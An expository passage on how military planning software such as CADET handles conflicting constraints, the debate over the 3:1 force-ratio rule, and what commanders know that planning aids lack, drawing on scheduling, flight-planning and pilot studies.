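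A simple version keeps the complete plan with the fewest violations found so far. In the two-task example, the program first assigns both tasks to unit 1, saves the resulting plan, which has one violation, and keeps searching. If unit 2 is available, it finds a plan with no violations and returns that. If unit 2 has broken down, it runs out of options and returns the saved plan, having proved that one violation is the minimum. The program can also abandon a partial plan once it has as many violations as the saved plan, because adding more tasks cannot lower that number.

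This design gives the officer a complete plan in both cases. If the search finishes, any flag means the constraints really conflict, although the program may have had a choice about which one to break.

A scheduling experiment from the same period suggests how much a search can gain. *Diagnosing and solving over determined constraint satisfaction problems* (1993) describes a program called DOC that gives up the least important constraints first. If the user rejects the result, DOC tries the next-best set, and continues until the user accepts a schedule. In a test on the 1992–93 season of the top Dutch football league, DOC reduced the number and importance of constraint violations by 56% compared with the league's existing schedule, which people had made with the help of mathematical methods. Many of the existing violations had therefore been avoidable. The researchers also concluded that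 DOC had to become more efficient before it could handle large problems.

Other programs loosen the constraints in stages. The method in *A study on constraint extraction and exception exclusion in care worker scheduling* (2025) learns rules from past rosters, including a ban on every sequence of shifts that never appeared in them. It first searches for a roster that obeys all the rules. If it finds none, it loosens the bans on longer sequences, because these may be missing from the past rosters by chance, and searches again. If that also fails, it starts removing workers' requests for particular shifts.

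Before anyone sees the roster, the order of these steps has already determined who loses out. A military planning aid built this way might always give up a fuel reserve before a minimum force ratio, even if the commander would prefer the opposite.

### Reporting the conflict itself

A program can report the constraints that clash instead of choosing which one to break. A minimal conflict set is a group of constraints that cannot all hold, but removing any one of them lets the rest hold. In the second version of the two-task example, the set contains four constraints: A needs unit 1, B needs unit 1, both need the same hour, and a unit can do only one task at a time.

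Khan uses a simple method to find such sets: the program removes one constraint at a time and tries to solve the problem again. If the problem is still impossible, the constraint was irrelevant and stays out, but if the problem becomes solvable, the constraint was part of the conflict and goes back in. Suppose the example also contains a rule that a task C must use unit 3. Removing that rule changes nothing, so the program discards it. Removing any of the other four makes a plan possible, so all four remain.

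A minimal conflict set contains more information than a flag on one task. CADET's flag on B does not include A, although moving A may be the easiest repair. Khan tested a program that looks for the causes of a conflict by inspecting the finished schedule instead of solving the problem again. For two of the seven impossible requests, the program identified the wrong cause. Another three requests could have used either of two kinds of satellite. One kind had no contact with the only ground station, and the other had 1.6 gigabytes of free storage when the image needed 1.8. Fixing either problem would have been enough, but the program reported only the missing ground contact. An operator might then have arranged an expensive extra contact instead of finding a little more storage.

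Khan designed this test case to produce such conflicts and also built the inspection method that did badly on it, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere. The solver took 6 milliseconds to make the schedule and 440 milliseconds to explain all seven rejections. On a larger problem with 200 requests, each explanation took about 11 seconds and the whole set took 14 minutes.

Large problems can also contain too many conflict sets to read. In *Human-Centred Feasibility Restoration*, Senthooran, Klapperstueck and colleagues (2021) built a system that arranges equipment in an industrial plant. Standard methods for listing every minimal conflict took a long time and gave users hundreds of sets. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) lets users rank their constraints by importance and uses the ranking to select which conflict to explain. It also tests constraints in groups rather than one by one, which makes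 it much faster.

One study suggests that people who know their own priorities can still miss the best compromise in a large problem, even after a program has explained the conflicts. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, which produced 224 minimal conflict sets. Each goal was worth points that the participants knew and the program did not, much as an officer knows better than a planning aid what matters in an operation. Participants could ask why a goal did not fit and what they would have to give up for it. After up to 15 minutes, only 19 participants had reached the maximum of 27 points, and the average was about 21. The participants were not professional planners, and all of them received explanations, so the study does not show how they would have done without any.

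### Proposing the smallest change

A conflict set is a group of constraints that can't all be met together, and a correction set is a group whose removal makes a plan possible. Either is minimal if it has no unnecessary members. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match clash in the evening, so they form the only minimal conflict set. The parent can give up either one, so there are two minimal correction sets. A correction set must contain at least one constraint from every conflict set. A single constraint may belong to several conflict sets, so fixing the conflicts one at a time can remove more constraints than necessary.

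Removing a constraint is often more drastic than necessary. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts Through Constraint Relaxations* proposes reporting the smallest loosening that would resolve the conflict, for example "if the deadline was 1 hour later, it would work". An officer can then ask higher headquarters for the extra hour.

Such flexibility made a large difference in the factory study. Bleukx and colleagues simulated thousands of disruptions, such as a team's absence or a storm that stopped all work for an hour. When the program could give jobs to other teams but not change their times, the smallest correction dropped an average of 6.29 jobs from the shift. When it could also move jobs to other times within their deadlines, the average fell to about one. A military planner might likewise keep an attack in the plan by starting it 20 minutes later.

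"Smallest" can mean several things. Suppose a program can repair a plan by making one task 60 minutes late or by making four tasks 10 minutes late each. If it minimises the number of violations, it chooses the single long delay. If it minimises the total delay, it chooses the four short ones, which add up to 40 minutes. *Example-Driven Intent Synthesis for Constrained Data Bundle Retrieval* (2026) compared similar options in a system that selects sets of text snippets. There, minimising the total change was faster but altered more constraints. In a battle plan, four short delays might be harmless, or might disrupt four separate moments when units have to act together. Choosing what to minimise requires military judgement, although it appears in the program as a technical setting.

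### Putting a price on violations

Many current systems make constraints soft, which means that a plan may break them at a price. The programmer adds a variable, called slack, that measures the size of each violation. The rule that SEIZE must start no more than 120 minutes before SECURE becomes

*b* − *a* ≤ 120 + ξ₁,

where *a* and *b* are the two start times and ξ₁ is the number of minutes by which the plan exceeds the limit. A minimum force ratio of 3:1 becomes *r* ≥ 3 − ξ₂. The solver then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, which includes a penalty λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ are the prices of a minute of delay and a point of force ratio.

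*TaxoConf* (2026), a system for arranging conference talks into sessions, uses soft constraints as a fallback. It never relaxes some rules, such as the rule that every paper must have a place or the rule against presenter conflicts, because a schedule that broke them would be invalid. It can break other rules, but each violation adds a penalty. The system reports which of these rules the schedule breaks and by how much, and the organisers either accept the schedule or change the available sessions. This is close to how officers used CADET, except that the solver has already searched for the set of violations with the lowest total penalty. A military tool could also treat some constraints as absolute, such as the rule that a battalion cannot be in two places at once.

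Setting the penalty weights is harder. Suppose one plan attacks 20 minutes late at 3:1, and another attacks on time at 2.8:1. If each minute of delay adds 1 and each point of shortfall in force ratio adds 50, the late plan has a penalty of 20 and the weaker attack a penalty of 10, so the solver returns the weaker attack. If each point of shortfall adds 150 instead, the weaker attack has a penalty of 30 and the solver returns the late plan. Whoever set the weights has in effect chosen which risk to take, perhaps years before the operation, and the officer sees only the plan the solver returns.

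Senthooran and colleagues avoided this problem because all the violations in their plant layouts were distances. The program could add up millimetres without weighting one kind of violation against another, and users could then choose which constraints they were willing to loosen. CADET's three kinds of violation, in time, supply and force ratio, have no common unit.

A program can also avoid fixed penalties by showing several plans. Bleukx and colleagues had their solver repair each disrupted schedule four times, ranking the same goals in a different order each time. When it tried first to keep jobs with their original teams, about 8 jobs changed teams and 23 changed times. When it tried first to keep the original times, about 23 jobs changed teams and 18 changed times. A military planning aid could show both the late attack and the weaker one. The researchers limited each repair to 25 seconds,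 only slightly longer than CADET took to produce a single plan.

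## How planners resolve conflicts of time, supply and force ratio

An officer who finds a marked violation in a plan can remove it, for example by finding another unit; leave it in but reduce the harm it would do; change the course of action so that it no longer arises; or accept it, if someone with the authority agrees. Which option makes sense depends largely on whether the plan is short of time, ammunition or troops.

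The CADET papers do not record how users chose to resolve violations. Kott and colleagues say that time violations were the most common, but give no counts for time, supply or force ratio. Rasch and colleagues counted how many matrix entries the officers at Fort Leavenworth edited, but did not note which edits dealt with violations or how. This section therefore uses constructed examples, with CADET's published figures where they exist.

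### A seizure that ends half an hour late

Army planners count time from H-hour, the moment an operation starts, so H+1:30 is 90 minutes in. In a hypothetical example, a battalion needs 90 minutes to seize a hill and cannot start before H+0:30. A second battalion must wait until the hill is taken before attacking past it, but must set off by H+1:30. The first battalion cannot take the hill before H+2:00, which is 30 minutes too late.

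CADET's published sample input contains a constraint of this type, under which a seizure must end between zero and two hours before an attack starts. If the seizure starts at minute *s* and takes *d* minutes, and the attack starts at minute *b*, the condition is

0 ≤ *b* − (*s* + *d*) ≤ 120.

Since *s* is at least 30, *d* is 90 and *b* is at most 90, the middle term is at most −30. To remove the violation, the officer has to gain 30 minutes from *s*, *d* and *b*, in any combination. Knowing where each number came from helps.

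The route may determine the earliest start. If CADET chose a covered track, a faster but more exposed road might save ten minutes. A preparatory task may also determine it, because CADET delays a seizure until all its prerequisite tasks have ended. One of those could be a refuelling stop that the officer is willing to skip. The choice of battalion may also matter. The officer may know of a closer one that is missing from CADET's list of candidates, or may be willing to take one from a less important job.

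The 90 minutes is an estimate that depends on how thoroughly the battalion is supposed to clear the hill. Ground and colleagues describe a version of the attack task in which the unit only wears the enemy down, which changes the length of the fight and the losses on each side. CADET also let a unit break off once the enemy had lost a set share of its strength. If an hour's fighting would leave only a few defenders on the hill, the officer could accept that result. The mark would disappear, but the second battalion would drive past the remaining defenders.

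The commander can move the H+1:30 deadline if it is the commander's own, but nobody on the friendly side can move it if the attack has to start by then because an enemy reserve arrives at H+2:15.

If none of this frees enough time, the officer can make the overlap less dangerous. Artillery could fire smoke and high explosive at the part of the hill not yet taken for the last half hour. The plan would still break its constraint, and CADET may have assigned the guns to another unit for that half hour. A larger change would be to alter the course of action, for example by sending the second battalion up a valley that the hill does not overlook.

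Accepting the violation means that the second battalion attacks at H+1:30 while the first is still fighting. Whether this is reckless depends on why the commander wanted the hill taken first. If the enemy has anti-tank missiles on the hill, the attackers spend half an hour under fire. If the commander wanted the hill as an observation post for later in the day, the overlap does almost no harm. In CADET's sample input, a time constraint consists of two activities, the start or end of each, and a range of minutes. It has no field for the commander's reason, so both cases would produce the same violation.

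The 30-minute shortfall is also less exact than it looks, because CADET's scheduling step uses a single calculated duration for each unit and task. Suppose the seizure could take anywhere from 50 to 130 minutes, with every length equally likely. The chance of finishing within the available 60 minutes is then (60 − 50) ÷ (130 − 50), or 12.5%. If the commander moves the deadline to H+2:00, the calculated 90 minutes fits and the violation disappears. The battalion would still finish late half the time, so an officer who wants better than even odds needs to find more than 30 extra minutes.

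### Ammunition that runs down

A supply problem builds up over hours, unlike a late attack, which breaks its constraint at one moment. In the consumption display that Kott and colleagues reproduce, unit 1-43's tank ammunition falls from 59% to 31%, dropping four percentage points each period, while its fuel drops about three. At this rate, the unit would run out of tank ammunition in the eighth period after the display ends, with fuel left for about six more periods. The display colours the low cells to draw the planner's attention, and Kott and colleagues warn that without human intervention the unit will become "critically low on ammunition".

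Suppose the commander wants every unit to keep at least 40%. Unit 1-43 falls below that in the sixth period, when it has 39% left.

The same display shows a possible remedy. A neighbouring unit, 1-42, has all its tank ammunition for the first five periods and still has 87% at the end. If the two units carry similar stocks and 1-42 takes over 1-43's share of the fighting after the fourth period, 1-43 stays at 47% and 1-42 finishes at about 71%. According to Ground and colleagues, CADET tracked resource use partly so that planners could find and use idle resources. The percentages do not show whether 1-42 is close enough to take over, or whether it would have to pass through 1-43's positions under artillery fire to do so.

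Another remedy is a resupply stop, which CADET's rules add in some situations. The printed rule for laying minefields adds a full resupply when a unit is low on both ammunition and fuel, and a refuelling stop when it is low on fuel alone, but it has no branch for a unit with plenty of fuel and too little ammunition. Kott and colleagues' prose description includes a check for whether the unit has enough mines, so the gap may exist only in the printed rule. If the program had the same gap, an officer would have had to notice the shortage and add the stop by hand.

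Planners can also reduce what a unit uses. CADET calculates how many rounds a minefield needs based on its purpose, because a field that only has to slow the enemy can be thinner than one that has to stop them. With six aiming points, using 16 rounds at each instead of 24 would reduce the total from 144 to 96. Ground and colleagues report that adding a purpose to artillery tasks, such as suppressing a target or destroying it, made the tasks fit specific situations much better.

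Whether a low stock is acceptable depends on what happens after the plan ends. A unit with 31% of its ammunition can still fight, and the shortage may never matter if trucks reach it an hour later, but it could matter a great deal if the enemy counterattacks before then. A plan that stops at the eighth period doesn't cover the resupply or the counterattack.

Supply vehicles that fall behind an advance are a harder case, because the problem gets worse the farther the force advances. In a constructed example, a convoy carries 40 units of fuel, drives at 20 kilometres an hour and needs a total of one hour to load and unload. The battalion burns 15 units an hour. When the battalion is 10 kilometres from the supply base, the round trip takes two hours and the convoy delivers 20 units an hour, more than the battalion burns. At 30 kilometres, the trip takes four hours and deliveries fall to 10 units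 an hour. Beyond about 17 kilometres, the battalion's stock shrinks even if every convoy runs on schedule.

CADET would prompt the planner to move the base forward. Moving it 15 kilometres cuts the round trip to two and a half hours and raises deliveries to 16 units an hour, just above what the battalion uses. But suppose the base delivers nothing during the three-hour move, while the battalion uses 45 units. If the battalion starts with 80 and has to keep 40, it reaches its minimum after two hours and 40 minutes, before the base reopens. The officer could have the battalion fill up to 90 units first, or halt it while the base moves. Halting saves fuel but delays the advance by three hours.

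Leaving the base where it is may be the better choice. At 30 kilometres the battalion's stock falls by a net five units an hour, so it can stay there for eight hours before the stock drops from 80 to 40. If the operation ends in six hours, the long supply line breaks no constraint.

### What a poor force ratio costs in CADET's formula

With time and supply, an officer can at least say what would go wrong. A poor force ratio is vaguer, and CADET's estimate of its consequences comes from one formula. For an attack, Kott and colleagues give the losses as

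attacker: *K* · *p*ₐ · (*D* · *t* · *p*ᵈ ÷ *A*)^0.41

defender: *K* · *p*ᵈ · (*D* · *t* · *p*ᵈ ÷ *A*)^−0.41

*A* and *D* are the strengths of attacker and defender, *t* is a factor for terrain, *p*ₐ and *p*ᵈ are factors for each side's posture, such as how well it has dug in, and *K* is a constant. The results are fractions of each side's personnel. CADET multiplies them by another constant to estimate equipment losses and adjusts the friendly side's losses for the type of activity.

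Halving the attacker's strength, with everything else unchanged, doubles the quantity in brackets and raises the attacker's losses by about a third (2^0.41 ≈ 1.33). The table applies the formula to a hypothetical attack in which the attacker loses 4% of its personnel at a force ratio of 3:1.

| Force ratio | Attacker's losses | Change from 3:1 | Change in defender's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 3.6% | −11% | +13% |
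| 3:1 | 4.0% | – | – |
| 2.9:1 | 4.1% | +1% | −1% |
| 2:1 | 4.7% | +18% | −15% |
| 1.5:1 | 5.3% | +33% | −25% |
| 1:1 | 6.3% | +57% | −36% |

Under the formula, an attack at 2.9:1 comes out about 1% worse than one at 3:1, the usual planning minimum. The formula therefore gives an officer no reason to treat that minimum as a sharp threshold.

But this kind of formula is a smooth curve, so if real attacks did tend to collapse below some force ratio, fitting it would show the collapse as a gentle slope. The formula also estimates only losses, not whether the attack succeeds. Suppose a battalion of 900 attacks at 3:1 and loses 4%, or 36 people. If only 450 of them attack, at 1.5:1, they lose 5.3%, or 24 people. Judged by casualties alone, the smaller attack looks better, but it does less damage to the enemy and may well fail to take the objective.

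The formula's origin also limits its value as evidence. CADET's developers found that the results of Trevor Dupuy's original equations did not match users' expectations. They assembled panels of serving and retired officers and, according to Ground and colleagues, changed the equations and coefficients until the results agreed with the officers' experience. This was sensible because Dupuy's data came from past wars, and staff officers would probably have ignored a tool whose casualty figures seemed absurd to them.

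CADET's loss estimates summarize what experienced officers believed in the 1990s. An officer with similar training was therefore almost certain to find a predicted loss of 5% plausible, and that agreement did little to confirm the estimate. The estimates could still help, since a panel's pooled judgement may be better than one tired captain's, and the program applied it to every engagement in the plan. But an officer who overruled a warning from CADET was disagreeing with other officers, and had no independent measurement to compare with their own view.

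### The dispute over three to one

The minimum force ratios that a commander would compare with such an estimate have hardly changed. *Mastering the Correlation of Forces* (Pires, Lusiani and Shawlinski) reproduces the table from the Army's 2024 planning manual, *FM 5-0*. The table still gives a minimum of 3:1 for an attack on a prepared position, but only 1:1 for a counterattack into the enemy's flank.

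Historians and officers have argued about the 3:1 rule for decades. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019), an Army major's monograph, cites a history that finds the rule in German doctrine from the war of 1870. The U.S. Army's 1976 operations manual used 3:1 mainly for defence, as the most a defender should expect to withstand, and told attackers to seek at least 6:1. General William DePuy, who was behind that manual, wrote in 1979 that the Army's analysts had arrived at 2.6 and that the Army used 3 because it was "a good round figure". Rounding up was dangerous for defenders, because a brigade facing 2.8 times its own strength is within a limit of 3 but over a limit of 2.6.

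The current force-ratio table seems to come from a text for students at the Army's staff college. *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), by the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, traces it to a July 1991 edition. That text gave a defender about an even chance against an attacker three times as strong, and offered the ratios as a way to lay out forces at the start of planning. Reinforcements, air support or a withdrawal could change the odds later. The institute considers this reasonable advice for a first layout, but objects to later manuals calling the table "historical".

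Its own data differ greatly from the rule. In its records of the Second World War, attackers most often had between 1 and 1.5 times the defender's strength, and they won 63% of those attacks. In later wars, they most often had between 0.54 and 0.97 times the defender's strength and won 75% of those attacks, though there were only 20.

These figures are strong evidence that attacks below 3:1 often work, but weaker evidence that a particular planned attack will, because commanders choose when to attack. Many of those who attacked at 1.2:1 presumably had another advantage, such as surprise or an enemy they knew to be exhausted. An officer without such an advantage should not expect to win 63% of the time.

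Christian summarises a debate among American scholars in the 1980s about which battles to count when testing the rule. Joshua Epstein used data collected by Dupuy's organisation to argue that attackers had achieved their objectives in half of the engagements studied despite being outnumbered. John Mearsheimer replied that the rule applied only to attempts to break through a prepared line, and that Epstein had included other kinds of battle. Christian sides with the critics and concludes that force ratios are invalid as planning tools. Dupuy had complained that it was easy to assemble one set of battles that supported the rule and another that refuted it.

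Samuel Huntington separately objected that what matters is the ratio at the point of attack. Suppose 12 battalions attack six that are spread evenly over three sectors. The overall ratio is 2:1, but if the attacker puts eight battalions into one sector and two into each of the others, the ratio is 4:1 in the first and 1:1 in the rest. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Army Force Ratios* (2018) gives an example from a 2017 Army diagram of a penetration, in which the ratio is 3:1 for the supporting operations, 9:1 for the decisive one and 18:1 for the leading battalion. CADET calculates a local ratio because it adds up the strengths of only the units listed as targets of an attack, so it leaves out any enemy reserve that is not listed.

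The force ratio also depends on how units are weighted. Pires and colleagues give a fictional case in which three light infantry battalions attack one armoured battalion, a ratio of 3:1 by number of battalions. If the armoured battalion is worth four light infantry battalions, the ratio falls to 0.75:1. In CADET's formula, that change would raise the attacker's expected losses by 77%. Planners set the weights using their own judgement, so two competent officers could enter the same forces and only one of their plans would show a violation.

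Even the slight fall in losses at higher force ratios in CADET's table is open to question. Pires and colleagues describe a current calculator in which the attacker's estimated losses also fall as the ratio rises. But the Dupuy Institute, writing about a similar calculator at the Army's staff college, maintains that historical analysis has found no correlation between force ratios and casualty rates. The idea that they are linked may come partly from the way armies run exercises. Lawrence (2009), in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios*, found an early version in a 1958 Army manual for exercises, which assessed casualties in inverse proportion to combat power.

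For these reasons, a force-ratio violation is the easiest of the three to accept, and Army doctrine more or less allows for it. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) notes that the manual then in use told planners not to base courses of action solely on force-ratio mathematics but offered the table as a starting point. An officer might reasonably treat a violation at 2:1 as a reason to examine that attack more closely.

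A hypothetical battalion planning to attack a prepared position held by a force half its strength has a 2:1 advantage. Adding half a battalion would raise the ratio to 3:1, as would using artillery to destroy a third of the defenders beforehand. The battalion could also choose a different route or time of attack, because CADET's formula multiplies the defender's strength by factors for terrain and posture. Cutting their combined effect by a third would reduce the battalion's expected losses to what they would be at 3:1 on the original ground.

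This would help less under the doctrinal table. Catching the enemy before they have finished digging in lowers the minimum to 2.5:1, which is still more than the battalion's 2:1. A different course of action could let the enemy advance and then counterattack into their flank, where the battalion has twice the strength the table requires. If none of these is possible, the commander can cancel the attack or accept the ratio. Pires and colleagues quote two Army writers who similarly advise reallocating forces and accepting the risk if the results do not improve.

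### Repairs that break something else

The discussion so far has treated each violation separately, but in a real plan, repairing one usually takes time, supplies or troops from another task. Kott and colleagues built CADET to handle planning, scheduling, routes, losses and supplies together because a change in any of these could alter the rest. They point out that a unit may have to do something quite different if it arrives minutes after the enemy instead of minutes before.

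Suppose two battalions of equal strength are racing for a ridge. If the friendly battalion arrives first and has time to dig in, it defends at 1:1, well above the doctrinal minimum of 1:3. If it arrives ten minutes late and the enemy has prepared the position, it must attack at 1:1, short of the 3:1 minimum. A sensible decision to stop for fuel may have caused the delay, so solving a supply problem can create a force-ratio problem elsewhere.

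The late seizure is a fuller example, with some invented details. Three companies, each as strong as the enemy force on the hill, are to take it. Two have 60% of their tank ammunition. The third has 15% and needs until H+0:30 to restock to 60%, so the seizure cannot start earlier. The fight takes 90 minutes and uses 20 percentage points of each company's ammunition, or 30 points if only two companies take part. No company may fall below 30%. The officer has at least four ways to remove the 30-minute delay.

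| Plan | Seizure ends | Lowest ammunition | Force ratio | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | H+2:00 | 40% | 3:1 | The next attack has to start 30 minutes before the hill is taken |
| Skip the restocking | H+1:30 | 0% | 3:1 | The third company runs out during the fight |
| Attack with two companies | H+1:30 | 30% | 2:1 | Expected losses rise by 18% |
| Delay the next attack to H+2:00 | H+2:00 | 40% | 3:1 | Its helicopters are available only until H+2:00 |
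| Borrow a company from the reserve | H+1:30 | 40% | 3:1 | The reserve cannot carry out its own task |

Skipping the restocking is the worst option, since it saves half an hour but leaves one company unable to shoot. Attacking with two companies is better than it first appears, because the third can follow at H+0:30 as a reinforcement and the extra losses are modest if CADET's formula is roughly right. That row is based on the assumption that two companies can take the hill as quickly as three, which may be optimistic.

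With either of the last two repairs, the seizure appears to have no problems. An officer who could see only the three companies and the hill would accept either one and consider the problem solved. The harm appears in the helicopters' schedule or the reserve's row of the matrix, perhaps several hours later in the plan, where another officer may be responsible. This is the best practical argument for Kott and colleagues' view that people should resolve violations while looking at the whole plan.

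Some of these effects also take time to appear. In CADET's published display, unit 1-43 has 87% of its weapons in the first period and 77% in the last. If an officer postponed one of its attacks from the first period to the last to gain time for artillery or supply, an attack planned at 3:1 would be made at about 2.7:1, assuming the enemy had lost nothing. By the formula, the extra losses would be about 5%. Nobody would have chosen the weaker attack, and the shortfall would appear only after the program recalculated the later periods.

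People are not especially good at following such chains. According to Ground and colleagues, courses of action that staffs analyse by hand commonly leave resources unused, assign support that is out of range, and give one unit too many jobs. An officer who repairs a plan by hand can make the same mistakes. For example, moving a battery to cover the hill may take it out of range of the crossing it was meant to protect.

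A program can check whether a repair causes new violations faster than a person can, as long as the affected constraints are in its model. For each proposed repair, it could recalculate the plan and list the violations that disappear and the new ones that appear. The published descriptions of CADET do not mention such a list. Its users could quickly rerun the program, but they then had to compare two plans of several hundred tasks to find out what their repair had made worse.

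## What the commander knows that the planning aid does not

CADET's designers left violations to officers partly because they had seen officers resolve them with knowledge the program lacked. Kott and colleagues give only one example, an imagined officer who says of a violation, "I am willing to accept this risk in this particular situation". This officer may have no information that CADET lacks and may just consider the objective worth the risk. Officers can have several kinds of knowledge that the program lacks, some easier to encode than others.

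### Facts about the unit, the ground and the enemy

CADET's sample input lists an infantry battalion at full strength and a corridor on which vehicles can move easily. Suppose the soldiers have been awake for 30 hours and a culvert on the corridor collapsed overnight. An officer who spoke to the battalion that morning knows both facts, but CADET would still schedule the march at normal speed. Local knowledge can also make a plan look better. For example, the officer may know that an enemy company has abandoned its position, so an attack with a poor force ratio may meet no resistance.

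A programmer can give a tool most facts of this kind if somebody has recorded them, and current military systems collect many of them automatically. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with data from many sources to identify targets. With it, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. A planning aid connected to such data could register the enemy company's departure within minutes. A language model could also read the engineers' report on the culvert, which nobody would have had time to turn into a rule for CADET. But Maven's speed at finding targets is not evidence that it would be good at repairing plans.

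Some facts never reach a report, such as how tired the battalion's commander sounded on the radio. A program may also have a fact but no measure of its reliability. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested a program that suggested routes around storms to airline pilots. The program used the same weather forecast as the pilots but treated it as certain, whereas pilots know that summer thunderstorms in Texas can grow quickly and unpredictably.

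### What the operation is for

A supporting attack often has too few troops to defeat the enemy in front of it. Ground and colleagues explain that its purpose is to help the main attack succeed, regardless of how much damage it inflicts on the enemy. The commander may therefore intend a force ratio of 1:1, even though a tool that applies the usual minimum would report a violation.

A tool could store the purpose of each task, and a current language model could probably extract many purposes from the commander's written intent. The model would have more trouble working out what the commander would give up to achieve them. For example, an order to seize a crossing quickly while preserving the force does not state how many casualties the commander would accept to seize it ten minutes sooner.

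Experts with the same information can also disagree about such trade-offs. In one of Layton and colleagues' test cases, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans faced an isolated storm near Dallas. Passing south of it took three minutes longer and used 368 pounds more fuel than passing north, but the storm was drifting northeast. Of the 30 pilots, 17 went north, 10 went south and 3 kept to the original route. The researchers concluded there was no objective way to say who was right.

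One flight-planning program let pilots set the most turbulence and rain they would accept before it looked for a route. A commander could set similar limits on delay or losses. But people may not know which trade-offs they would accept until they see a particular choice, which is a good reason to show them an infeasible plan and the constraints it violates.

### Borrowed guns and waived rules

Officers also know whom to ask for help. Suppose a brigade is one artillery battery short, and its fire support officer phones a friend in the neighbouring brigade, who agrees to lend one for an hour. A tool with live data could show which of the neighbour's guns were idle, but not whether the neighbour could spare them, because idle guns may be waiting for a counterattack. The neighbouring commander would still have to agree to the loan, even if software drafted the request.

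The flight-planning program had a similar gap. It let pilots draw routes only along established airways, but a pilot can normally ask a controller for permission to fly directly between two points.

Some constraints are conventions that can be waived. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilot study, gives the example of 33,000 feet, an altitude reserved for eastbound flights over the continental United States. Controllers may let a westbound plane use it when there is no eastbound traffic. A program that stores both this rule and the length of a runway as plain constraints would flag violations of either in the same way, even though controllers can waive only the altitude rule.

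This is probably the easiest kind of knowledge to add, because each rule needs only a note saying whether it can be waived and by whom. *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, describes a military tool that partly does this. The tool, also called Weasel, lists the courses of action an enemy might take. Users can switch off its "soft" rules about enemy behaviour, such as the rule that the enemy will cover every avenue of approach, but they can view and not change its "hard" rules. The designers acknowledged that few rules in any field are truly fixed, but they hesitated to make more of Weasel's rules adjustable because users might change an important one by accident.

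The note should also include the reason for the rule. The eastbound rule keeps planes from meeting head-on, so it is safe to waive when no planes are coming the other way. A planner who knows only that people often break the rule may break it when there is oncoming traffic.

### What planners leave out

The officers who planned continuous drone coverage without counting each aircraft's time on the ground treated a physical limit as optional. In the earlier example, an officer who dismissed a warning because two drones had always been enough would leave the target unwatched for one hour in five.

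The officers had planning experience, but according to Ground and colleagues, they had generally planned one or several individual missions, and few had thought through what continuous coverage requires. The Army's attack helicopter units already had a way to deal with the same problem, by choosing whether to send in one platoon at a time, one company at a time or the whole unit at once, but the officers planning drone flights did not apply this knowledge.

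Experience can also mislead the experts who supply a program's rules. CADET's expert advisers predicted that ground commanders would use drones mainly to check information they already had. The developers traced this view to an older generation's experience with Army aircraft that bad weather often grounded. Younger officers used drones as a main source of intelligence. Similarly, leaders who had not worked with attack helicopters tended to undervalue them or leave them out of plans. If a program's rules and its user's training come from the same generation of officers, the program's plans may underuse or omit such aircraft without the user noticing.

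The common errors in manual planning, such as double-booking a unit, are mostly bookkeeping errors. A program is better placed to catch these than a tired officer with several hundred tasks to check. Hayes and colleagues found a related weakness when they watched intelligence analysts at work. Even experts overlooked plausible enemy plans because they struggled to consider every option while tracking all the constraints. Some also became fixed on unstated assumptions and forgot to question them when the situation changed.

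### Pilots who received a poor route

Layton and colleagues tested what happens when a planning program gives experts bad advice. Their 30 airline pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program and gave everyone the same four cases. In the first version, pilots drew their own routes and the program calculated fuel and arrival times. The second could also suggest a route when a pilot asked. The third displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

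The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made particular choices in the first three cases.

| Version | Case 1: took the program's reasonable route | Case 2: took the more efficient northern side | Case 3: took the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Suggestion on request | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 | 10 | 4 |

In the second case, suggestions helped. Four pilots who drew their own routes went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind display, so they did not realise that the southern route had strong headwinds.

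In the third case, the automatic suggestion was bad. It sent the plane between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, because the program did not account for uncertainty in the forecast. Of the ten pilots who got the suggestion automatically, four accepted it, compared with one of the ten who drew their own routes. Smith and colleagues say the automatic design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the evidence is weak because the groups were so small. If five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the suggested route with either design, a random split would put at most one of them in the drawing group about 15% of the time.

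The pilots' behavior before choosing is more informative. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions examined more than one general direction in detail, compared with five of those who drew their own routes. The pilots with suggestions did not simply obey the program. Several worked out a western route and rejected it only because of moderate turbulence in its last third. They then accepted the eastern route because they had no other plan in front of them. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

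The pilots presumably all knew that forecasts can be wrong, but the program's design affected whether they used that knowledge. In the first case, pilots who drew a route leg by leg had to zoom in on a point where the shortest path passed close to the storm. Many then asked what would happen if the storm moved, and chose a wider path. Most pilots who received suggestions from the program viewed the whole route on a national map and never examined that point closely.

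This weakens the argument that an officer's knowledge makes up for gaps in the program's rules, because the officer also has to think of the right fact at the right time. CADET resembled the automatic version in that it displayed a complete plan before the officer had worked through the details. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, added 27 airline dispatchers to the 30 pilots and concluded that a program's early suggestion can change both how people assess the situation and how they judge the alternatives.

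Drawing a route by hand did not guarantee a good one. One pilot chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion, because he picked each leg separately and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another went so far east that he used 24% more fuel than the better western route.

### Officers who received an incomplete list

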